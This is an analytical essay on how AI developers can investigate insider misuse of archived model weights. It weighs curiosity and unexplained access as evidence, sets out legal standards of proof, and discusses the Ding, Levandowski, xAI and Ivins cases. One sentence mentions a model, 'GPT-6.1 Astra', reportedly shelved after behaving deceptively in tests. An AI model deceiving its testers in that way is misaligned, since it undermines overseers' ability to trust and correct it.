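Curiosity is far more common in hospitals. In 2007 a New Jersey hospital suspended 27 employees for looking at the actor George Clooney's records, and the next year the UCLA Medical Center moved to dismiss at least 13 for looking at the singer Britney Spears's. Verizon's 2018 report on breaches of health data covered 1,368 incidents, of which 58% involved insiders. Of those insiders, 48% acted for money and 31% out of fun or curiosity, for example by looking up celebrities or family members.

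Access logs can look the same whether an employee is curious or plans to sell what they find. Lawanda Jackson, a UCLA employee, told a reporter in 2008 that she had only been looking at patients' records, but she later pleaded guilty to selling information about them to a tabloid. A reviewer can just as easily mistake curiosity for intent to sell, because most people who look up a famous patient don't plan to sell the information.

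Hospital software deals with this partly by flagging records instead of employees. It commonly flags any access to the records of a famous patient, a colleague, or someone who shares the employee's surname or address, and staff then check whether the employee was involved in that patient's care. AI developers could do the same for models likely to attract curiosity. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after it behaved deceptively in tests, is an obvious candidate because many researchers would like to see that behavior for themselves. If every researcher needs approval to access such a model, the developer doesn't have to decide whose interest is excessive.

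The hospital figures also suggest that how useful interest is as an indicator depends on the type of misuse. Someone who restores a retired model for a private conversation is probably interested in the model, while someone who copies one to sell may care only about the price.

### What curiosity adds to an unexplained read

None of these samples gives a usable likelihood ratio, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 60% of custodians who misuse weights show unusual interest, and 20% of honest custodians do. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. If one custodian in 1,000 misuses weights, then showing unusual interest raises the odds that a custodian is a misuser from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%.

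About 5,000 custodians would work at 250 archives of the hypothetical size, and five of them would be misusers. Three of the misusers would show unusual personal interest, but so would 999 honest custodians. A lack of interest would only halve the odds that a custodian is a misuser, since 40% of misusers and 80% of honest custodians show none.

The ratio also depends on workplace culture. If 40% of honest custodians showed the same interest, which seems quite possible in a research laboratory, the ratio would fall to 1.5. At 60%, it would fall to 1, and the interest would give a reviewer no evidence either way.

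Suppose the custodian has also made a read that no ticket, project or colleague can explain. If 50% of misusers and 1% of honest custodians make such a read, its likelihood ratio is 50. The read alone raises the chance of misuse from 0.1% to 4.8%. Multiplying the two ratios gives 150, which would raise the chance to 13%.

That multiplication assumes that honest custodians who make unexplained reads are no more curious than other honest custodians. But curiosity causes both indicators. People fascinated by an old model search for documents about it, and they are also the most likely to load it without opening a ticket. Once the reviewer knows about the unexplained read, the custodian's curiosity is less surprising, whether or not she has done anything wrong.

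The exact rule uses the second indicator's frequency among people who already have the first. With M and I again standing for misuse and innocence, U for an unexplained read and C for unusual interest, it is:

combined ratio = [P(U|M) / P(U|I)] × [P(C|M and U) / P(C|I and U)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 honest custodians are unusually interested, and 2.5% of them make an unexplained read, compared with 0.625% of the other 800. Each group then contributes five people. The overall rate is still 1%, but half of the honest custodians with an unexplained read are unusually interested, instead of a fifth. If 60% of the misusers with such a read are unusually interested, the second bracket is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. The combined ratio is 60 and the chance of misuse is 5.7%, barely more than the chance based on the read alone.

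The next table varies the overlap among honest custodians and keeps the misusers' share at 60%.

| Honest custodians with an unexplained read who also show interest | Ratio added by interest | Combined ratio | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 3 | 150 | 13.1% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 75 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 60% | 1 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 37.5 | 3.6% |

In the last row, learning that the custodian was curious lowers the probability of misuse, because curiosity is an innocent explanation for the read. Investigators rarely treat curiosity as evidence against misuse.

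Among custodians with unexplained reads, curiosity might still be more common in misusers than in honest custodians. That would raise the figures, but only up to a limit. If half of the honest custodians with such reads are curious, the second bracket cannot exceed 2 even if every misuser is curious, so the chance of misuse cannot exceed about 9%. The 13% figure is too high whenever more than a third of those honest custodians are curious.

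Unexplained reads and signs of personal interest are sometimes the same evidence counted twice. For example, a reviewer might count five evening restores as "unexplained reads" and then cite the same five restores as evidence of interest because the employee "keeps going back to this model". An undisclosed job with a rival is more useful evidence because it comes from a different source, and ordinary fascination with an old model does little to explain it.

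### Watching for interest before any suspicious act

Supporters of early monitoring point out that evidence that appears only when someone copies a model may come too late to stop the copying. The alleged questions about OpenAI's meeting rooms came about six weeks before staff found the recorder. Asking Alfozan about them in August might have prevented some of the recordings that prosecutors later described. Reviewing the existing records would have required no new surveillance equipment.

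They can also answer the objection about weak ratios by choosing narrower indicators. "Interested in Saudi Arabia" would fit many innocent people, but "asks where executives meet, with no meeting to arrange" would fit far fewer. Suppose that 10% of misusers and 0.1% of honest staff asked this. The ratio would be 100, but the indicator would miss 90% of misusers. Such a rule is also much easier to write after reading a criminal complaint than before.

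Opponents object that early monitoring puts people under suspicion for things they are allowed and even encouraged to do. In the invented archive, a 20% rate of honest interest would put about four innocent custodians under extra scrutiny at any time, probably including the researchers who know the old models best. If custodians learn that reading too much about a model draws attention from security staff, some will read less, and the developer may lose someone who would have noticed a missing checkpoint.

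Questions about who has access would make the worst indicator. A thief might ask them, but so would an auditor, a new manager or an employee worried about lax controls, as some at OpenAI were. A developer that treated such questions as a warning sign would flag the employees most likely to report weaknesses in its security.

CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device* also reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October after finding that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers argued in a public letter that the abrupt dismissals could create uncertainty and undermine a culture in which researchers raise safety concerns. Their case did not involve monitoring personal interest, but extending scrutiny from what staff do with information to what they seem curious about would make that uncertainty worse.

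A developer can keep records of searches and questions without routinely reviewing them. Reviewers would open a person's records only after independent evidence gave them a reason, such as an unexplained read, an unapproved copy or a failed hash check. This gives up some early warning, but the records can still be used to connect a known act to a person, which is the use the Alfozan case best supports. It also avoids scrutinizing employees who have done nothing more than be curious.

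How much warning the developer gives up depends on its access controls. If a second person approves every restore and a reviewer checks every read, an employee who is curious about a stored model has few ways to misuse it unnoticed, and monitoring that curiosity in advance adds little. Early monitoring is more useful where thousands of employees can ask an internal assistant about almost anything, but it would also flag the most innocent people there. Limiting what the assistant will answer is a better first step. An engineer who doesn't organise executive meetings doesn't need to know where they take place, and the assistant can refuse to tell him without anyone having to judge why he asked.

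## What an organisation may do with such evidence

In the example of a curious custodian who made an unexplained read, the chance of misuse came to about 6%. Whether a developer should act at 6% depends on what it plans to do. Answering a question would take an innocent custodian a few minutes, while being dismissed for theft could end her career.

Let p be the chance of misuse, H the harm a response does to an innocent person, and B the harm it prevents if the person is guilty. On average, the response does more good than harm if

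p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

If H and B are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual standard in civil courts, a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not). The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio makes H ten times B and raises the threshold to 91%, though courts generally decline to put a number on the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt".

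Suspending someone's access for two weeks has a much lower threshold. If the suspension does a fiftieth of the harm that stopping a theft would prevent, it is worthwhile when the probability of theft is above about 2%. The developer in the example could therefore suspend the custodian's access but would be far from justified in dismissing her. To raise the probability above 50%, the developer would need further independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17. To raise it above 91%, the ratio would have to be about 167.

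### Six responses and their standards of proof

| Response | Usual standard | What departure from custom can add | What personal interest can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the custodian | None | A sufficient reason to ask | A reason to ask sooner about an unexplained read |
| Suspend access | None in law for most US private employers; an unresolved concern about a specific act is a fair minimum | Enough for a short suspension if the act could be irreversible | Very little |
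| Open an inquiry | Specific facts that a neutral person would find suspicious | Questions for the inquiry to answer | A reason to check for outside ties, once there is a suspicious act |
| Dismiss | None for at-will staff; under just cause, usually a preponderance and sometimes more | Proof that the custodian knew what colleagues expected, if the custom was universal | A possible motive |
| Sue | Preponderance of the evidence | Evidence of what staff had permission to do | Evidence of what the custodian wanted the material for |
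| Refer to prosecutors | None for the referral; beyond a reasonable doubt for a conviction | Evidence of knowledge | Evidence of intent, if it dates from the time of the act |

Suspending a custodian's access to the weights causes little disruption if custodians seldom open the archive. The suspension should apply only to that access and leave pay unchanged, and it should expire unless someone renews it in writing. A developer that suspends a custodian soon after she reports a danger risks a claim of retaliation.

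Unlike a question, an inquiry involves collecting records about a person. Before anyone searches those records, the developer should write down the act under investigation, the period and the records it needs. Otherwise an inquiry into one restore can turn into a search of five years of messages for anything discreditable.

Arbitrators who apply just cause often demand clear and convincing evidence when the employer alleges theft or dishonesty, because a finding of theft makes it harder for the employee to get another job. California's Supreme Court required less in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), which concerned an employee whose contract allowed dismissal only for good cause. The employer had to show that it reached its conclusion honestly, on reasonable grounds, and after an appropriate investigation that gave the employee a chance to respond, but it didn't have to prove that the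 misconduct had happened. A developer could meet this standard and still be wrong about the custodian, so the quality of its investigation matters a great deal.

Long before trial, a company that sues can ask the court for an order forbidding use of the material. It must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Such an order is useful for weights, although it cannot recall a copy that has already reached somebody else.

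### Linwei Ding and the proof of intent

Google took four of these steps against Linwei Ding within a month. It questioned him on 8 December 2023, suspended his access and searched his records about three weeks later, and referred him to the FBI on 5 January 2024.

He uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

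Google's systems logged the uploads, but nobody noticed them for more than a year. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that the company's software records six million uploads and downloads from staff devices every day. In early December 2023, security staff noticed 66 newer files, some of which contained information about employees, and worried that Ding meant to recruit colleagues for a new employer. He told the investigator, Bradley Fuller, that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He then signed an affidavit saying he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case.

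Asking Ding was the right first step, but his affidavit showed only what he was willing to sign. A search of his earlier uploads would have contradicted it. Google made that search after an outsider told the company, on about 29 December, that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China for 7 January. The FBI searched his house on 6 January.

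At trial his lawyers said he had taken notes to remember his own work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. One of his lawyers told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. On 29 January 2026 the jury took about three hours to convict him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

Theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires the person to intend or know that the act will benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. The timing of Ding's first uploads was damaging on the theft counts, because he made them in the same month as a video call with the chairman of a Chinese start-up, which offered him a job in June. He later told investors that he could replicate Google's platform. Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming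 evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his own company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts failed because the evidence of intent concerned what Ding did after the uploads had ended. In the autumn of 2023, he approached state-owned companies and applied to a government talent programme. A prosecutor argued that a jury could trace the plan back to May 2022, but Judge Chhabria answered that it was "very hard" to infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October, Courthouse News reports. The government also suggested that Ding had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer, but Chhabria said it had not put that case to the jury. He acquitted Ding of espionage in August 2026, finding that the later evidence "merely suggested" a wish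 to make money from the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

An investigator who finds signs of personal interest needs to know when that interest arose. If a custodian copies a model in January and a rival first contacts her in June, the rival's job offer is poor evidence of why she made the copy.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500. He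 was appealing his conviction in October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned entities.

### Preserving logs and identifying the user

Investigators should secure the records before they question anyone. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip but left his laptop working. The next morning he deleted thousands of files from it, and Google locked it half an hour later. The laptop's activity log recorded the deletion, which became evidence against him, but a developer cannot count on having such a record.

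An organisation can preserve a log by copying it, computing a hash of the copy, and storing both where neither the custodian nor the log's administrator can change them. A written record lists everyone who has handled the copy. Once a company expects a lawsuit, US civil procedure requires it to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep the other side from using them, a judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

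Routine deletion can destroy as much evidence as a suspect can. Google found uploads that were up to 19 months old. If it had kept its logs for only a year, it would have lost all records from before the end of December 2022, including those of the first three rounds of uploads, which held 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets. An archive can avoid this by keeping its short log for as long as it keeps the weights.

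A log entry identifies only an account, so investigators still have to show who was using it. Someone may have stolen the custodian's password, a colleague may have used her unlocked machine, or an AI agent may have acted with her permissions. Even when the answer seems obvious, investigators should check whether the session came from her own device, whether she used a physical security key, and where she was at the time.

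Ding's case shows why one such record isn't enough. Google's entry logs recorded him at its California office on three days in December 2023 when he was in China. Video from the entrance showed another employee scanning Ding's badge. According to the indictment, Google's system was supposed to alert security staff when someone's badge scan and network login came from different places, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch. The employee who scanned the badge, a former intern, testified that colleagues often did this for one another after Google began requiring office attendance. If so, Google could infer little from a badge record about where someone was, or from an improper scan about whether there was a plot.

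Once the records are safe, investigators should look for innocent explanations, starting with those they can check without naming the custodian, such as storage moves, scheduled jobs and recent changes to the log's format. Then they can ask the project lead about approvals, and finally ask the custodian an open question, such as "What was this restore for?" She should answer before she sees their theory, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she remembered the answer or worked it out from the theory. Investigators should check each answer against a source she doesn't control.

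Officials can also lose evidence because of how they conduct an interview. At least 18 officers entered Ding's home and handcuffed him, and two FBI agents then took him away in a police car for an interview. They told him he was not under arrest, but a judge ruled that he could not reasonably have felt free to leave. Because the agents had not read him his rights, the jury never heard his answers. Company investigators acting on their own generally don't have to give that warning, but a court may ask whether they were really acting for the police.

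### Business records and evidence of habit

A statement made outside court is usually inadmissible in the United States if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. This is the hearsay rule, and an approval ticket in which a manager wrote "approved for study 12" falls under it. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records if five conditions hold:

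1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
2. The organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such records was a regular practice.
4. A qualified witness or a written certification confirms these facts.
5. The opposing side does not show that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

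An archive can meet these conditions easily if it issues a ticket for every restore, but it will struggle with the third if it issues tickets inconsistently. A memo that an investigator writes to build a case against a custodian may fall outside the exception, because it is written for litigation and not as part of the archive's ordinary work.

Many courts do not treat an automatically generated computer entry as hearsay, since no person made the statement. The developer still has to show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data is genuine, typically by comparing hashes, which is another reason to compute a hash at the start.

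Rule 406 allows evidence of a person's habit, or an organisation's routine practice, to prove that they acted the same way on a particular occasion. Suppose the head of the archive has confirmed every spoken permission by email for five years. If a custodian claims that she had spoken permission and no email exists, the routine is evidence that nobody gave it. The official notes to the rule stress the number of examples and how uniform they are, as Mittenthal did for workplace customs. In the invented archive, 24 of the 30 restores had tickets for a named study, which would probably not qualify as a uniform routine.

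Rule 406 helps to establish what happened, but it doesn't make a custom a duty. If a custodian departs from a routine, the developer still has to show that the departure was wrong.

Evidence of personal interest falls under Rule 404, which forbids using someone's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it. A developer could not use a custodian's nosiness to argue that she opened the file. But it could offer her messages about a job with a rival to show motive, if a judge finds them relevant and not unfairly prejudicial.

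### Anthony Levandowski and Xuechen Li

Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, had much stronger evidence against Anthony Levandowski than a departure from usual practice. Its 2017 lawsuit against Uber alleged that in December 2015, while still a Google engineer, he searched for instructions on reaching a design server, installed the software he needed and downloaded about 14,000 files. According to the suit, he then connected a memory-card reader to the laptop for about eight hours and later wiped the laptop. He left in January 2016 and founded a company that Uber bought that year.

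Each of these acts could be innocent, since engineers routinely install software and wipe laptops, but the sequence was hard to explain. Waymo also had evidence from a different source, a supplier that had mistakenly copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's design.

Normal practice at Waymo helped Uber's case. Uber pointed to an internal email in which a Waymo engineer described the server as holding low-value material. If colleagues routinely copied the whole collection, the number of files Levandowski copied was weak evidence of his purpose, and the evidence that mattered was the card reader, the wiped laptop and his new company.

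Uber dismissed Levandowski in May 2017 and settled with Waymo during the trial in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document that tracked the project's progress, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Waymo sued the company that hired its engineer, and xAI later did the same. xAI first sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI and had admitted this in a handwritten statement. The next month, a judge temporarily barred him from related work, and xAI also sued OpenAI.

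Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI with prejudice on 15 June 2026, so xAI cannot file it again (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports that the judge considered questions about a candidate's past work routine in hiring. OpenAI says that Li never worked there.

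That ruling did not decide the separate case against Li, and coverage of it reports no judgment against him. Access logs can be strong evidence that an employee took a file, but the company that recruited the employee is liable only if evidence connects it to the taking or use of the secret.

### Reasonable measures and the employer's own conduct

Information counts as a trade secret under US federal law only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A developer that sues a custodian under that law must therefore show that its own security measures were reasonable.

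Ding's lawyers relied heavily on the argument that Google had not reasonably protected its trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company labelled confidential material incoherently (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). The indictment listed badge-controlled doors, logging of file transfers, staff training and signed confidentiality agreements, and it said that Google restricted the trade secrets in question to staff whose duties required them. The jury sided with the government. Google's measures had failed to catch Ding for over a year, but the law requires only reasonable protection.

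In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals* (2019), a federal judge in Illinois refused to grant a maker of grinding wheels an order against a former executive because the company had done almost nothing to protect its supposed secrets. It had no confidentiality agreement with him, and its policies were vague.

Judge Richard Posner gave two reasons for the requirement in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991). A company that spends money guarding information probably considers it valuable, and a rival who has well-guarded information probably got it improperly. The second reason is an informal likelihood-ratio argument, since possession is better evidence of wrongdoing when there are few innocent ways to get the material.

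A policy gap can weaken a developer's case about weights in two ways. If staff kept convenience copies on ordinary servers and managers knew, the defence can argue that the developer did not treat the file as a secret. The custodian can also argue that she had, or believed she had, permission to copy it. The developer could rebut much of the first argument by showing encryption, a list of 20 custodians and a complete log, but it would need a rule or a very clear custom to rebut the second.

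A trade secret claim may also be harder to make over a retired model, because the model may have lost value. If anyone can download an equivalent, the developer may need to show that the weights still reveal something about its methods. A custodian who runs an old model for amusement on the developer's own machines has probably not stolen a trade secret, because the secret stayed on those machines.

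The company that sues normally has to prove these points. Morrison Foerster's *A Lesson in Jury Instruction Hygiene* (2026) describes an appeal in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set aside a trade-secret verdict because the burden of proof had been put on the wrong party.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax flask

The inquiry into the 2001 anthrax letters is the best-known case based on a custodian's role and unusual working hours. Someone posted the letters to US news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, kept a flask of anthrax spores labelled RMR-1029. Geneticists working with the FBI found four distinctive mutations in spores from the letters and traced the combination to that flask.

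Ivins's custody of the flask made him an obvious suspect, but it was not enough to single him out, because more than 100 people had access to the flask or to samples from it. If they had all been equally likely to be responsible, the starting probability for each would have been about 1%.

Door records showed that Bruce Ivins spent far more evenings than usual in the high-containment laboratory shortly before the 2001 anthrax letters were posted. Investigators said he had no good work reason for this, while Ivins said he went there to escape tension at home. In 2011, ProPublica, Frontline and McClatchy jointly reported that he had also worked late in other parts of the institute, which the prosecutors' chart of his laboratory hours left out. How unusual the evenings looked therefore depended on whether they were compared with his hours in that laboratory or across the institute.

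If such a rise in hours were ten times as likely for the culprit as for an innocent colleague, it would raise a 1% chance of guilt to about 9%. The Justice Department had other evidence, including a sample from Ivins that it considered misleading, his statements about the attacks, and his decades-long fixation on a student sorority that had an office near the postbox. It said it had ruled out the other people with access. But the fixation is a form of personal interest, and it is relevant to the letters only if one accepts the department's account of why he chose that postbox.

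In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also judged the link between the spores and the flask weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The department replied that its case had never depended on science alone.

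No court tested either position. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, and the department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

Investigators had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill lost his job, and the government later cleared him and settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. An employer can limit this kind of harm by sharing a custodian's name only with the few people who need it until the inquiry reaches a finding.

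### Who reviews the reviewers

Ivins had helped the FBI early in the inquiry by examining spores from one of the letters. The bureau needed anthrax experts, and many of them worked in the laboratories it was investigating. An AI developer will have the same difficulty, because the archive's custodians understand its logs best.

NIST's catalogue advises organisations not to let the same people administer both access controls and audit records. A developer should also separate its log administrators from its investigators. Log administrators should not be able to open an inquiry, and investigators should have read-only access to the records. Investigators could also misuse their access to colleagues' files and messages, so the system should log their searches and send that log to someone outside their team. Abuse would then usually require two groups to cooperate.

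A custodian who faces dismissal should be able to see the log entries used against her, point out missing records and appeal to someone who took no part in the inquiry. For serious allegations, the developer can hire an outside examiner, although an examiner it pays may want to please it. Letting the custodian's own expert examine the preserved copy is a better safeguard, and both sides can use the hash to confirm that they are examining the same file.

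None of these arrangements prevents hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked to judge before the city had decided, 24% thought the risk justified the cost. Of those told that a flood had since occurred, 57% thought the city should have taken the precaution, even though they had the same information about the earlier risk.

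The same error can occur with old logs, because an investigator who already suspects someone can search them until something looks odd. Suppose a reviewer checks 12 independent features of a custodian's record, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual. An innocent custodian then has a 46% chance of at least one unusual result, and across 20 innocent custodians the reviewer should expect 12 unusual results in total. Hindsight is a greater danger when the evidence is late hours, repeated restores or other behaviour that nobody questioned when it happened than when the log records an act that was plainly forbidden at the time, such as Ding's uploads to a personal account.

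A developer can test a suspicious pattern by giving an outside reviewer six logs without names, one from the suspected custodian and five from colleagues with similar duties. The reviewer doesn't learn which log prompted the inquiry and must say which, if any, looks improper. Someone guessing would choose the suspect's log one time in six, and two reviewers guessing independently would both choose it one time in 36. If neither reviewer picks that log, the investigators should ask whether they would have found it suspicious without already suspecting its owner.
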